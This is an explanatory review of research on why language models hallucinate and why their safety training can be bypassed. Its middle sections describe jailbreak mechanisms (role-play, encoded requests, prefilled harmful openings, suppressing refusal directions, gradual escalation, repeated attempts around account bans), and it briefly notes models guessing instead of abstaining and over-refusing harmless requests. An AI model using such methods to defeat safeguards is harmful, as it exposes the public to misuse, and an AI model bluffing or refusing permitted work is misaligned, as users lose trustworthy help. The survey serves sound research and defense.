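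This theorem needs more assumptions than its title suggests. It assumes that each document contains at most one fact, that all the facts are true, that false statements vastly outnumber true ones, and that no unseen statement is much more likely to be true than the others. It also assumes that the model writes without a prompt, and the proof does not cover abstention. The 2025 version added prompts and abstention. Kalai and Vempala also wrote that their result should not be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable, because post-training can reduce hallucination by making a model less calibrated.

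Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested how the hallucination rate changes with the monofact rate. They used bigram models, simple language models that predict each item from the one before it, because these take so little compute that thousands can be trained. Each fact listed an actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year from the film database IMDb. They trained each model on 10,000 facts, varying how often facts were repeated, and had it generate 10,000 more. As the monofact rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

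A slope of one half is compatible with the theorem, because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which rose along with the monofact rate. But it also means the monofact rate alone doesn't predict how much a model hallucinates. Miao and Kearns found that the exact numbers varied considerably with the type of model and the data, and they treated the bound as a guide to the direction of the effect.

They then changed calibration deliberately by repeating a small part of the training examples, in some cases only 5%, while fine-tuning larger language models on short biographies. The repetition made the models overconfident about the facts in those examples. It also reduced hallucination by up to 40% without lowering accuracy, and the reduction was statistically significant in six of eight configurations. This is good evidence for the predicted trade-off between calibration and hallucination, and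 it casts doubt on the common practice of removing all duplicates from training text. However, the facts were artificial, the repeated training was on a small scale, and Kalai and Vempala themselves reviewed the article for the journal.

### Why post-training leaves the guessing in place

These bounds apply only to base models, and post-training can make a model less calibrated. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, the base model was well calibrated and the post-trained model was less so. Post-training also reduces hallucination, as OpenAI found with InstructGPT in 2022. The second half of the argument by Kalai and colleagues addresses why some hallucination remains after post-training.

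Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Under this rule, a guess never scores lower than an abstention. A random guess at a birthday, for example, earns 1/365 of a point on average. The proof assumes only that some available answer is right and that every abstention scores 0. It also applies to a model with a search tool when the search fails to find a clear answer.

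Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential benchmarks, including tests of science, mathematics and programming. Nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Its instructions suggest 5 or 6 points for a fair reply that contains hallucinations, but 3 or 4 for one that does not help the user. A grader might give "I don't know" the lower score.

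Separate hallucination tests that penalise errors already exist. Kalai and colleagues think these tests have limited effect, because a developer who makes a model abstain more will lower its scores on all the other tests. In their example of two OpenAI models, o4-mini scores slightly higher than GPT-5-mini for accuracy on a test of short factual questions, even though o4-mini gets more than three-quarters of them wrong and GPT-5-mini usually abstains.

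Their remedy is to penalise errors in the main tests and to state the penalty in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and an error costs t/(1 − t), where t is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. A model whose answer has a probability q of being right can expect:

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when q is greater than t, so answering pays only when confidence exceeds the threshold. With t = 0.75, an error costs 3 points. A model that is 60% sure expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 and should abstain, while one that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 and should answer. (The preprint gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, which is a misprint.)

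| Threshold t | Cost of an error | Expected score if 60% sure | Expected score if 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, used in several school and university entrance exams. Kalai and colleagues add that the model should be told the penalty. Otherwise, a developer has to pick one level of caution for all purposes, and the model will score poorly under some penalties. If the question states the penalty, one model can do well throughout by guessing when wrong answers carry no penalty and abstaining when the penalty is high.

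The *Nature* version tested whether stating the penalty for errors in the question would change which methods look worthwhile. It applied a simple way to reduce hallucination, in which a model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree, to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 factual questions. Under ordinary grading, the method made every model look worse. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy, for example, fell from 71% to 61%. When the question stated that an error would lose 1 point, the method raised Gemini's average score from 0.46 to 0.55 and also improved the other three models' scores. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the method, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

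Scores also improved when the stated penalty was zero, but that result is less informative because it came from a different method than the one that lowered accuracy under ordinary grading. With no penalty, a model has no reason to abstain, so the researchers had each model choose the better of its two answers instead.

The experiment shows that grading can make a useful method look harmful. It doesn't show that grading is why hallucinations persist, since nobody trained two otherwise identical models under the two grading rules and compared them. Developers also don't have to train on the benchmarks they report. Kalai and colleagues reply that scores influence all of development, including the choice of data and algorithms, which is plausible but hard to check from outside. Max Schwarzer's account of GPT-5, in which a faulty reward function contributed to hallucinations, gives their view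 some support.

There is also a practical objection, which Kalai and colleagues accept. Users rarely state how serious an error would be for them, so a model that abstains well when the prompt includes a penalty for errors might still guess in everyday use. Someone would have to decide what the model should do when the prompt doesn't include a penalty.

### Whether every model must hallucinate

Other researchers make the stronger claim that no model of any kind can avoid hallucination. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) gave an early proof by diagonalisation, the method Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

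Every language model is a computer program, so one can list all the models as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and all possible prompts as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. One can then define the "true answer" to s₀ as any answer that differs from h₀'s, the true answer to s₁ as any that differs from h₁'s, and so on. Under this definition, every model gets at least one prompt wrong, whatever its size, design or training data.

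*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) presents this proof and a stronger one, in which every model is wrong on infinitely many prompts. The stronger proof has a small error. It chooses which model prompt k should contradict by taking the remainder when k is divided by k + 1, but that remainder is always k, so each model is still contradicted only once. The theorem still holds, because the proof can be fixed by going through the models in an order that returns to each one infinitely often, such as 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 2, ...

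The "truth" in these proofs is a function constructed to differ from every model's answers, and it has nothing to do with the world. The theorems show that no model is right under every conceivable definition of the truth, which is much weaker than showing that every model is wrong about birthdays or court cases.

Infinitely many errors may also matter little in practice, because most possible prompts are far too long for anyone to type, and a model could fail on infinitely many of them without a user ever noticing. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves that a single definition of acceptable answers can make every model fail on infinitely many prompts, but argues that the probability of encountering such a failure can still be made tiny.

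The proofs also count abstention as failure. If h₀ responds to s₀ with "I don't know", the construction makes some other response the true one, so h₀ is wrong. The theorem needs this assumption, because otherwise a program that always answered "I don't know" would never fail, and the theorem would be false. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) states the assumption explicitly. Its example is a request for a grammatical sentence that the model cannot generate. Any sentence the model produces contradicts the request, and "silence or refusal is a failure to complete the task". A refusal can reasonably be called a failure to complete the task, but it contains no false statement and so is not a hallucination.

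Mohsin and colleagues give another proof that does not rely on an invented truth. The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program. If a language model made only finitely many mistakes on such questions, one could solve the halting problem by storing the right answers to the questions it gets wrong in a table and using the model for all the others. Since that is impossible, the model must make infinitely many mistakes.

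But the theorem allows the model only two answers, 1 for "halts" and 0 for "runs forever". A system that could also abstain could easily avoid mistakes. It could run the program for a thousand steps, answer "halts" if the program stops in that time, and otherwise abstain. It would never give a wrong answer, though it would be unhelpful about many programs.

Their remaining arguments are that a model of limited size cannot reproduce every possible function, and that learning many unrelated facts takes many examples. These arguments are closer to the singleton bound and to real hallucinations, because storage and training data really are limited. But they show only that a model will lack some answers, and it hallucinates only if it answers anyway.

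OpenAI's preprint makes the general reply with an example of a system that never hallucinates. The system uses a database to answer a fixed list of questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and a calculator for sums such as 3 + 8. It answers "I don't know" to everything else. This is consistent with the preprint's bound because such a system has a large δ. In the birthday example, a model that always abstains puts all its probability on a response that the training text may rarely contain. δ is then close to 1 and cancels the rest of the bound.

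The reply refutes the claim that hallucination is logically unavoidable, but it applies less to useful chat models, because a fixed database cannot answer a question that nobody anticipated. The preprint cites proofs by other researchers that, for broad classes of languages, a model which generalises beyond its training text must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. OpenAI also accepts that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer. A useful model therefore has to abstain on questions it cannot answer correctly, which requires some internal sign of which questions those are.

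### What happens inside a model before it answers

Ferrando and colleagues, and Anthropic in its 2025 circuit-tracing work, looked inside models for features that track whether a name is familiar. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) summarises research of this kind as finding entity-recognition circuits that produce hallucinations when they misfire. This would fit the statistical account if a name can be familiar when the fact in question is not. For example, a training set might mention a scientist hundreds of times but give her birthday once or never.

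Nguyen and colleagues asked why a model answers a question despite internal signs that the question is unanswerable. They studied ten post-trained models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. They used three datasets, each of which combined answerable questions with one kind of unanswerable question: open questions with no definite answer, reading questions whose passage lacks the answer, or multi-step questions with a necessary document removed.

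Before a model writes its first token, it gives every possible token a score. Nguyen and colleagues calculated a margin by taking the highest score among tokens that begin an answer and subtracting the highest score among tokens that begin an abstention. A positive margin predicts that the model will answer. The sign of the margin matched what the model did in 97.6% of cases.

When an unanswerable question was paired with an answerable one, the unanswerable question had the lower margin 81% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance. But the margin was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to 41% for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model.

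To find the components that lead a model to answer or abstain, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each attention head, which moves information between tokens, and each MLP sublayer, which processes the information at one token. They tuned the gates to separate answerable from unanswerable questions, then added pressure to open them all and, separately, to close them all. The components whose gates resisted the pressure made up the circuit, a median of 5.2% of all components. Those that promote answering were mostly in earlier layers, and those that promote abstention were mostly in later ones. They concluded that the push to abstain is often too late and too weak to reverse the push to answer.

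Their interventions support part of this. Amplifying the abstention components by up to three times reduced unsupported answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised wrongful abstentions on answerable ones from 32.0% to 41.5%. Amplifying the answering components instead reduced wrongful abstentions to 21.0% and raised unsupported answers to 41.8%. At ten times their normal strength, the answering components nearly eliminated wrongful abstentions, but the abstention components could not eliminate unsupported answers even at a thousand times.

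Removing components gave a less tidy result. Removing the abstention components made the models answer more, as expected, with 17.1% of decisions flipping from abstaining to answering and 7.8% flipping the other way. But removing the answering components also made the models answer more, with 31.7% of decisions flipping to answering and 3.4% to abstaining. It also made the margin much less able to separate the two kinds of question. The "answering" components therefore seem to carry much of the information about whether a question can be answered, so describing the components as two groups with opposite effects is too simple.

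In 81.4% of cases, a small classifier that used the circuit's activity as input correctly decided whether to answer. This was 12.2 percentage points better than using the models' own margins. The same kind of classifier did about as well as the margins when its input came from randomly chosen components.

These findings fit the second half of the statistical account better than the first. If right-or-wrong grading teaches models to guess, they should register a question as doubtful and answer it anyway. But all ten models were post-trained, and the study did not take the same measurements on their base versions, so it cannot show whether grading, pretraining or something else made the push to abstain so weak. It does not test the singleton bound because it excludes wrong answers to answerable questions, which include questions about a missing birthday.

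## Why safety training can be bypassed, from theory and model internals

Developers train a model to refuse after it already has most of its abilities. In *Jailbroken*, Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt proposed two reasons why those refusals fail. The first is competing objectives, where a prompt makes the model's training to be helpful conflict with its training to refuse. The second is mismatched generalisation, where a prompt draws on an ability that safety training never covered.

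### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Developers train a chat model to predict text, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. These goals conflict when a harmful request comes with a harmless-looking instruction about the form of the reply, such as playing a character, and an ordinary refusal would break that instruction. Post-training penalises a model for refusing harmless instructions, so the model tends to comply. Once it has begun a reply in the requested form, its pretraining makes it unlikely to switch to a refusal.

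Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt checked that the instructions themselves mattered. One such attack worked on a quarter of 32 harmful requests to GPT-4, but on none when they kept its format and reversed its instructions.

Mismatched generalisation arises because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. A model may learn to read a code or an uncommon language from the web, while the requests it learns to refuse are probably mostly in ordinary language. GPT-3.5 Turbo could not understand requests in one such code, so the code was of little use for jailbreaking it. GPT-4, the more capable model, could understand them, and it answered some that it would have refused in plain English.

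*Jailbroken* therefore argues that making models larger will not solve either problem. The RLHF method OpenAI used for InstructGPT penalises a model for moving too far from its pretrained version, so the conflict between predicting text and refusing is part of the training objective. A larger model also acquires more abilities, and safety training has to cover each of them.

Training against known attacks helped only with those attacks. Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play attack in the study, though it also refused a harmless request phrased as role-play. At least one of 28 attacks still succeeded for each of the 32 harmful requests.

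The evidence for the two causes is indirect because the researchers could not see how OpenAI and Anthropic had trained their models. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called them a "prominent hypothesis" and described the reasons for particular failures as "insufficiently understood". The causes can overlap. A request written as a story gives the model an instruction to follow and may also look unlike anything in the safety training.

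### Refusals that depend on the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training mostly changes how a reply begins, which they called shallow safety alignment. Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version, which had no safety training, gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the same instructions. Starting the base model's reply with a refusal phrase reduced its rate of harmful replies to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. The base model had already learned from ordinary text that a refusal usually continues as a refusal, so safety training could make a model look safe by teaching it only to begin with one.

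When the base and chat versions of Llama and Gemma were compared on harmful answers, their predictions differed greatly for the first few tokens and much less after that. When the chat models were given the opening of a harmful answer to continue, their rate of harmful replies rose from near zero to over 50% as the opening got longer.

People who run a downloaded model can write part of its reply themselves. Users of a chat product normally cannot, but a prompt can have a similar effect by making a compliant opening more likely. Competing objectives and shallow alignment therefore describe much the same failure, the first in terms of training goals and the second in terms of the model's output.

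Qi and colleagues suggested two reasons why safety training mainly affects the opening of a reply. People who write example refusals do not normally begin with part of a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. In RLHF, the model earns rewards for replies it wrote itself, and once nearly all of its replies to harmful requests begin with a refusal, it gets little practice at recovering from a harmful opening.

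Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, gave a mathematical explanation. When a model learns to imitate a refusal, the push on each correct token's score is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. For example, the push is 0.98 if the first word of the refusal has a probability of 0.02, but only 0.05 if a later, more predictable word has a probability of 0.95.

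Their theorem assumes that the base model gives each later token a probability above 1 − ε. The sensitivity of its later predictions to parameter changes is then below C√(2ε), where C limits how strongly the parameters affect the scores. But in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the average probability settled at roughly 0.5. With ε = 0.5, the bound is C, which is no restriction. The explanation may still be right, because the average can be 0.5 even if the model predicts many tokens almost perfectly. But the theorem doesn't show that the effect is as large as the one Qi and colleagues measured. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also traces shallow alignment to a training signal that gets weaker later in the reply.

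Lyu and colleagues also found that extending a refusal would not be enough, because a short harmful passage in the middle of a refusal could make the rest of the reply harmful, even after the model had been refusing for many tokens. They concluded that a model has to learn to recover at any point in its reply.

Shallow alignment seems to be a common but not a necessary result of training. The method in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) suppressed unsafe text well past the opening of a response. Averaged over three models, its suppression score between tokens 20 and 100 was 9.0, compared with 3.3 for a standard method. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes current models as shallow but reports a design in which the model assesses the request before it commits to an answer. In that design, the effect of training was spread across the assessment. These measurements require access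 to a model's probabilities, so they come from open models and may not hold for the newest versions of Claude or ChatGPT.

### From one refusal direction to several

As a model processes text, each layer represents each token as a list of numbers, called activations. A concept often corresponds to a direction, meaning a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across those numbers. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues found such a direction for refusal in each of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Suppressing it made the models answer harmful requests they otherwise refused, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

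This intervention requires access to a model's internals, so the finding does not give users of a hosted product a new attack. However, it helps explain some text-only attacks. Arditi and colleagues found that one type of jailbreak, which adds a computer-generated string to the request, weakened the signal along the same direction.

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) later showed that a single direction was too simple an account of refusal. They found several directions that affect refusal independently of one another, as well as cones of directions. If two directions form the edges of a cone, any mixture of them with positive weights also controls refusal.

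Their results also suggest that the original direction represented more than refusal. In Gemma 2 9B, suppressing it lowered the score on TruthfulQA, a test of popular falsehoods, from 61.1 to 52.8. Suppressing a direction chosen to have fewer side effects lowered the score only to 56.7. An intervention aimed at refusals can therefore also change how often a model repeats falsehoods.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 sets of requests that a model might decline. Some requests were harmful, while others were incomplete, had no definite answer or required something the model could not do. The refusal directions for these sets were often quite different, with typical pairs scoring 0.4 to 0.6 on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Yet strengthening any of them had almost the same effect, raising refusals of harmful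 and harmless requests together. The choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal.

Suppressing the safety direction nearly eliminated refusals of harmful requests, but the models still declined about 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond their abilities. Refusing harmful requests and declining unanswerable ones therefore seem to rely on overlapping but not identical mechanisms. A jailbreak that bypasses refusal of harmful requests does not necessarily make a model hallucinate more.

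*Minionese* (2026) summarises work by Zhao and colleagues (2025), who found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal in a model's internal representations. A jailbreak could suppress the refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful.

*HARC* (2026) compared the harm and refusal signals under three attacks. A role-play attack left the harm signal intact but lowered the refusal signal. An attack that disguised the request as a programming task lowered both, so the prompt looked much like a harmless one internally. The first result fits competing objectives and the second fits mismatched generalisation, although these matches are interpretations. In the third attack, another model repeatedly reworded the request. This reversed the harm signal and activated the refusal signal, but the target model still complied, which fits neither cause as well.

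With the role-play and rewording attacks, both signals became strong again while the model was writing the harmful reply, too late to change it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) also found that the internal harm signal grew clearer further into a reply, although it appeared mainly when the researchers inserted the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Nguyen and colleagues had found a similar weakness behind hallucinations: the push to abstain often came too late and was too weak to stop an answer.

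### Whether some prompt will always work

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that, under certain assumptions, a behaviour that training has made rare but not impossible can be brought out by some prompt. They describe the model's distribution over text, P, as a mixture:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P₋ is an ill-behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the ill-behaved component before the model has read a prompt. Each sentence has a behaviour score between −1 (very bad) and +1 (very good). The theorem makes three assumptions:

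- α is greater than zero.
- After any prompt, the average score of sentences from P₋ is at most γ, a negative number.
- P₋ and P₊ stay distinguishable. In text drawn from P₋, each new sentence favours P₋ over P₊ by more than β on average, measured as the logarithm of the ratio of its probabilities under the two.

There is then a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, for any ε above zero. The number of sentences it needs is:

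(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

The proof works like updating the odds on two explanations. The odds in favour of P₋ start at α to 1 − α, and each sentence typical of P₋ multiplies them by about e^β. With β = 5, that is a factor of 148, so three sentences multiply the odds by more than three million. If α is one in a million and ε is 0.1, the formula gives 3.5, so four sentences are enough. If better training makes α a million times smaller, the formula gives 6.3, so seven sentences are enough.

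Wolf and colleagues used Llama models to estimate realistic values of 18 to 30 for log(1/α) and 5 to 20 for β. With ε = 0.1, those ranges imply prompts of two to seven sentences. In an experiment on disagreeable behaviour, the chat version of Llama 2 13B lost its alignment after roughly three sentences. They could not extract the real P₋ from the model, so they substituted a version fine-tuned to behave badly.

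The theory also applies to some common defences. A system prompt that encourages good behaviour increases the length of prompt needed to elicit bad behaviour, roughly in proportion to the system prompt's own length. Generating n replies and keeping the best-behaved one adds only (log n)/β sentences to that length, or about 1.4 for a thousand replies when β is 5. In a conversation, the model's own refusals become part of the text it reads, so the user has to supply more text to overcome them.

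The theorem's assumptions are stronger than the short statement of the result suggests. The model must contain a component that behaves badly after every prompt and stays distinguishable however long the text gets. Giving bad text some tiny probability, as language models do with almost any text, is not enough. Wolf and colleagues found evidence of roughly this structure for personality traits and political attitudes, but this is not evidence that it exists for dangerous technical help. The theorem also covers only the next sentence, so it does not guarantee a long, accurate set of instructions. No prompt can extract knowledge that a model lacks.

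#### What this means for a product with classifiers

The theorem covers a model alone, so it leaves open whether a chat product that also has safety classifiers can be jailbroken. If the classifiers block every reply that shows the behaviour, the product's probability of showing it is zero and the theorem does not apply. If they miss some, the probability is above zero, but the proof still doesn't hold for the product. It assumes that the attacker can give the model any text, and the classifiers may block the sentences that would make the behaviour more likely.

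In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that for some models, no filter can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones if it runs much faster than the model. The proof hides a harmful instruction inside a time-lock puzzle, a cryptographic puzzle that is quick to make but slow to solve. The model has enough computing time to solve the puzzle and follow the instruction, but the filter does not. In a second theorem, they constructed harmful outputs that a filter cannot recognise even with more computing time than the model.

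These results depend on cryptographic assumptions, and Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their main proof behaves in a contrived way. The theorem shows that such models exist, but it does not show that Claude or ChatGPT is one of them. It does rule out a guarantee that a filter that uses little compute can protect every model. *Jailbroken* argues more practically that safeguards need to be about as capable as the model they protect, because a filter will miss a request written in a code it cannot decode.

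Both theorems concern filters with no access to the model's internals. A classifier that reads internal signals has more information. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), a study of small models, a monitor that read the harm signal caught every harmful request in one type of attack, with no false positives. Strengthening the same signal to make the model refuse worked much less well. The best settings restored 71% to 83% of refusals but also made the model refuse 40% to 50% of harmless requests. This favours a separate monitor over adjusting the model, at least for that attack. Such a monitor might be less likely to catch an attack like the programming disguise in *HARC*, which weakened the harm signal in the prompt.

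### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

A safeguard that nearly always works can still fail against someone who keeps trying. If each try independently succeeds with probability p, the probability of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 0.1% chance per try, that probability is about 10% after 100 tries, 63% after 1,000, and 95% after 3,000.

Repeating a jailbreak attempt can work partly because chat models choose words at random. Qi and colleagues pointed out that if safety depends on the first few tokens, an unlucky choice among them can start a harmful reply. When a developer turns this randomness off, sending the same prompt 1,000 times is little more likely to produce a harmful reply than sending it once.

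The tries are also not independent if some requests are much harder to jailbreak than others. Suppose each try has a 1% chance of success for a tenth of harmful requests and no chance for the rest. The average is still 0.1%, but an attacker who makes 1,000 tries at one randomly chosen request succeeds only about 10% of the time, because repeated tries don't help with the other 90% of requests.

An attacker who learns between tries is more likely to succeed. If each of the first 500 tries has a 0.1% chance of success and the attacker then finds an approach that raises it to 0.5%, another 500 tries bring the total probability of at least one success to about 95%. Small changes in the setting can matter even more. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept each attack fixed and changed only the system prompt, using ordinary descriptions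 of a personality. One attack's success rate against Llama-2-7B rose from 2% to 58%, while a different attack's rate against Llama-3.1-8B fell from 54% to as little as 2%. The formula may therefore give the wrong probability for a product if the success rate was measured with a different system prompt.

Account bans limit the number of tries. Suppose each unsuccessful try has a probability d of getting the account banned. The chance of success before a ban is:

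p / (p + (1 − p)d)

With p = 0.1% and d = 1%, this is about 9%, no matter how many times the attacker tries. With d = 10%, it is about 1%. But an attacker who can open ten accounts, each with a 9% chance, succeeds about 61% of the time, which is almost the original figure. The value of a ban therefore depends on how hard it is to get another account and whether the developer can link one person's accounts.

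| Situation, at a 0.1% chance per try | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1,000 independent tries | 63% |
| One account, 1% chance of a ban after each failure | 9% |
| Ten such accounts | 61% |
| One account, 10% chance of a ban after each failure | 1% |

Delays also weaken bans. If a developer reviews an account's conversations only after 200 tries, the attacker has an 18% chance of succeeding before the first review. A developer who finds a jailbreak afterwards cannot take back the reply, but can stop the attacker from using the method again. Bans also do little when 1,000 different people make one try each, because none of them has a suspicious history. The chance that at least one succeeds is again 63%, although that person may not be able to do much harm.

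An attacker may also need more than one success. If a task requires answers to five separate requests, each with a 0.1% chance of success per try, the attacker needs 5,000 tries on average. A universal jailbreak removes most of this protection.

### Patching a jailbreak and raising its cost

A programmer can usually fix an ordinary software flaw by finding the faulty code, changing it and testing that the same input no longer causes the failure. A refusal depends on billions of parameters that also do other work, so developers have no single line of code to correct. They can train the model to refuse a known jailbreak, but they cannot be sure which rewordings the training will cover. If it covers too much, the model refuses harmless requests, as Claude v1.3 did with role-play.

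Some jailbreaks are also hard to distinguish from normal use. Russinovich and colleagues describe one in which the user starts with innocent requests and gradually escalates, relying on the model's tendency to stay consistent with its earlier replies. Many harmless conversations develop in the same way. Because the technique also works on people, the researchers see its success as a natural result of training a model to continue text as a person would. They argue that there is "no simple 'fix'" and recommend several layers of safeguards.

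Classifiers make patching somewhat easier because a developer can update them without retraining the main model. The update still has to generalise to new wordings, and it doesn't protect copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

The case against seeking a perfect fix is that a safeguard can be useful without being unbreakable. Anthropic thinks perfect resistance is probably out of reach for now, but making jailbreaks more expensive would still deter many attackers. If each try costs $1 in fees and time and has a 0.1% chance of working, a successful jailbreak costs $1,000 on average. Cutting that chance to 0.001% raises the average cost to $100,000 and lowers the chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries from 63% to 1%. Wolf and colleagues offer some theoretical support. In their analysis, a better-aligned model takes a longer prompt to jailbreak, so a limit on prompt length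 could act as a safeguard.

That support is limited, because in their formula the prompt length grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. They also found signs that RLHF increases β, which would shorten the necessary prompt. However, a prompt's length is a poor measure of how hard it is to find. A four-sentence prompt may take months to find, and the theorem sets no minimum on that work, particularly for an attacker who cannot see inside the model.

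Average cost can also mislead when attackers share what they find, because one person may spend months on a universal jailbreak that thousands of others then copy for free. Automation also lowers the cost of each attempt, and *Jailbroken* had already used language models to write parts of its attacks in 2023. The cost argument is therefore strongest when a developer can quickly detect and block a shared jailbreak. It is weaker when a single success would be a disaster, because a well-funded group might pay $100,000 for one.

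Using a downloadable model with no refusals is one of the easier routes that Blue41 described. Once jailbreaking a hosted model is harder than that, further resistance to jailbreaks protects the public mainly against misuse of abilities that downloadable models do not yet have.

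## Tests of hallucination and of methods to reduce it

A hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by some total, and testers choose different totals. Suppose a model gets 100 questions, answers 60 correctly and 10 wrongly, and declines to answer the other 30. Its errors are 10% of all questions, 14% of the 70 it answered, and 25% of the 40 it did not answer correctly.

The 10% figure shows how often a question leads to a false answer, and the 14% figure is more useful for deciding whether to trust an answer the model has already given. The 25% figure measures how often the model answers wrongly instead of abstaining, among the questions it doesn't get right. This rate can rise even as a model improves. If the model learned the answers to 20 of the questions it had left blank, it would have 80 right, 10 wrong and 10 unanswered. It would make the same number of errors, but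 this rate would double to 50%.

### Short factual questions

Questions with one short answer, such as a name or a date, are the easiest to grade. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), by Jason Wei and colleagues at OpenAI, describes SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 such questions. One person wrote each question, and a second person had to reach the same answer independently. The researchers kept only questions that a GPT-4 model had got wrong at least once, which makes SimpleQA harder than an ordinary quiz.

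PersonQA is OpenAI's internal test of facts about people. The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*, the testing report published with the models in April 2025, gives PersonQA hallucination rates of 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini, compared with 16% for the older o1. However, o3 also answered more questions correctly than o1, 59% against 47%. OpenAI attributed this to o3 making more claims overall, both correct and false. The smaller o4-mini, which has less world knowledge, answered only 36% correctly.

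OpenAI published the opposite case that September, in a comparison of o4-mini and GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA. The last two columns of this table can be calculated from the first three.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, as a share of questions answered | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 76% | 99% |
| GPT-5-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 54% | 33% |

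Per 100 questions, GPT-5-mini gave 49 fewer wrong answers than o4-mini, entirely because it abstained more often. It also gave 2 fewer right answers, and more than half of the answers it did give were wrong.

The testing company Artificial Analysis introduced AA-Omniscience in November 2025. The test covers 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A software agent writes the questions from reliable documents, and people review them (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). Models answer from memory, without tools. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a guess helps only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. Kalai and colleagues recommended this kind of penalty for errors.

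The company also reports a hallucination rate, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and abstentions. This rate, 25% in the example above, is easy to misread as the share of all answers that are false. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reports a rate of 91% for that model and explains that it concerns questions the model cannot answer. A model with a 91% rate that answered 55% of the questions correctly would be wrong on 41% of them.

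### Results for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4

Models have improved much on this test in one year. At its launch, only four of 40 models had a net score above zero, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Claude Fable 5.2 now scores 67 on a harder set of questions, because version 1.1, from October 2026, dropped those that models had found too easy.

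Fable 5.2 leads because it answers more questions correctly. It gets 79% right at its highest effort setting, which allows the most reasoning before an answer. Its net score of 67 implies that it answers about 12% of the questions wrong. Dividing that 12% by the 21% it did not answer correctly gives a hallucination rate of about 57%. Because the published figures are rounded, the rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.

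Gemini 4 Carbon's low rate comes from a different balance of answers and abstentions. Voss (2026) writes in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* that the model hallucinates on 4.2% of factual questions. Artificial Analysis' leaderboard shows the same rate, rounded to 4%, but it is again a share of the responses that were not correct, not of all questions. Voss adds that this was the lowest rate among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. Carbon was therefore wrong on at most 2.3% of all the questions (4.2% of the other 55%).

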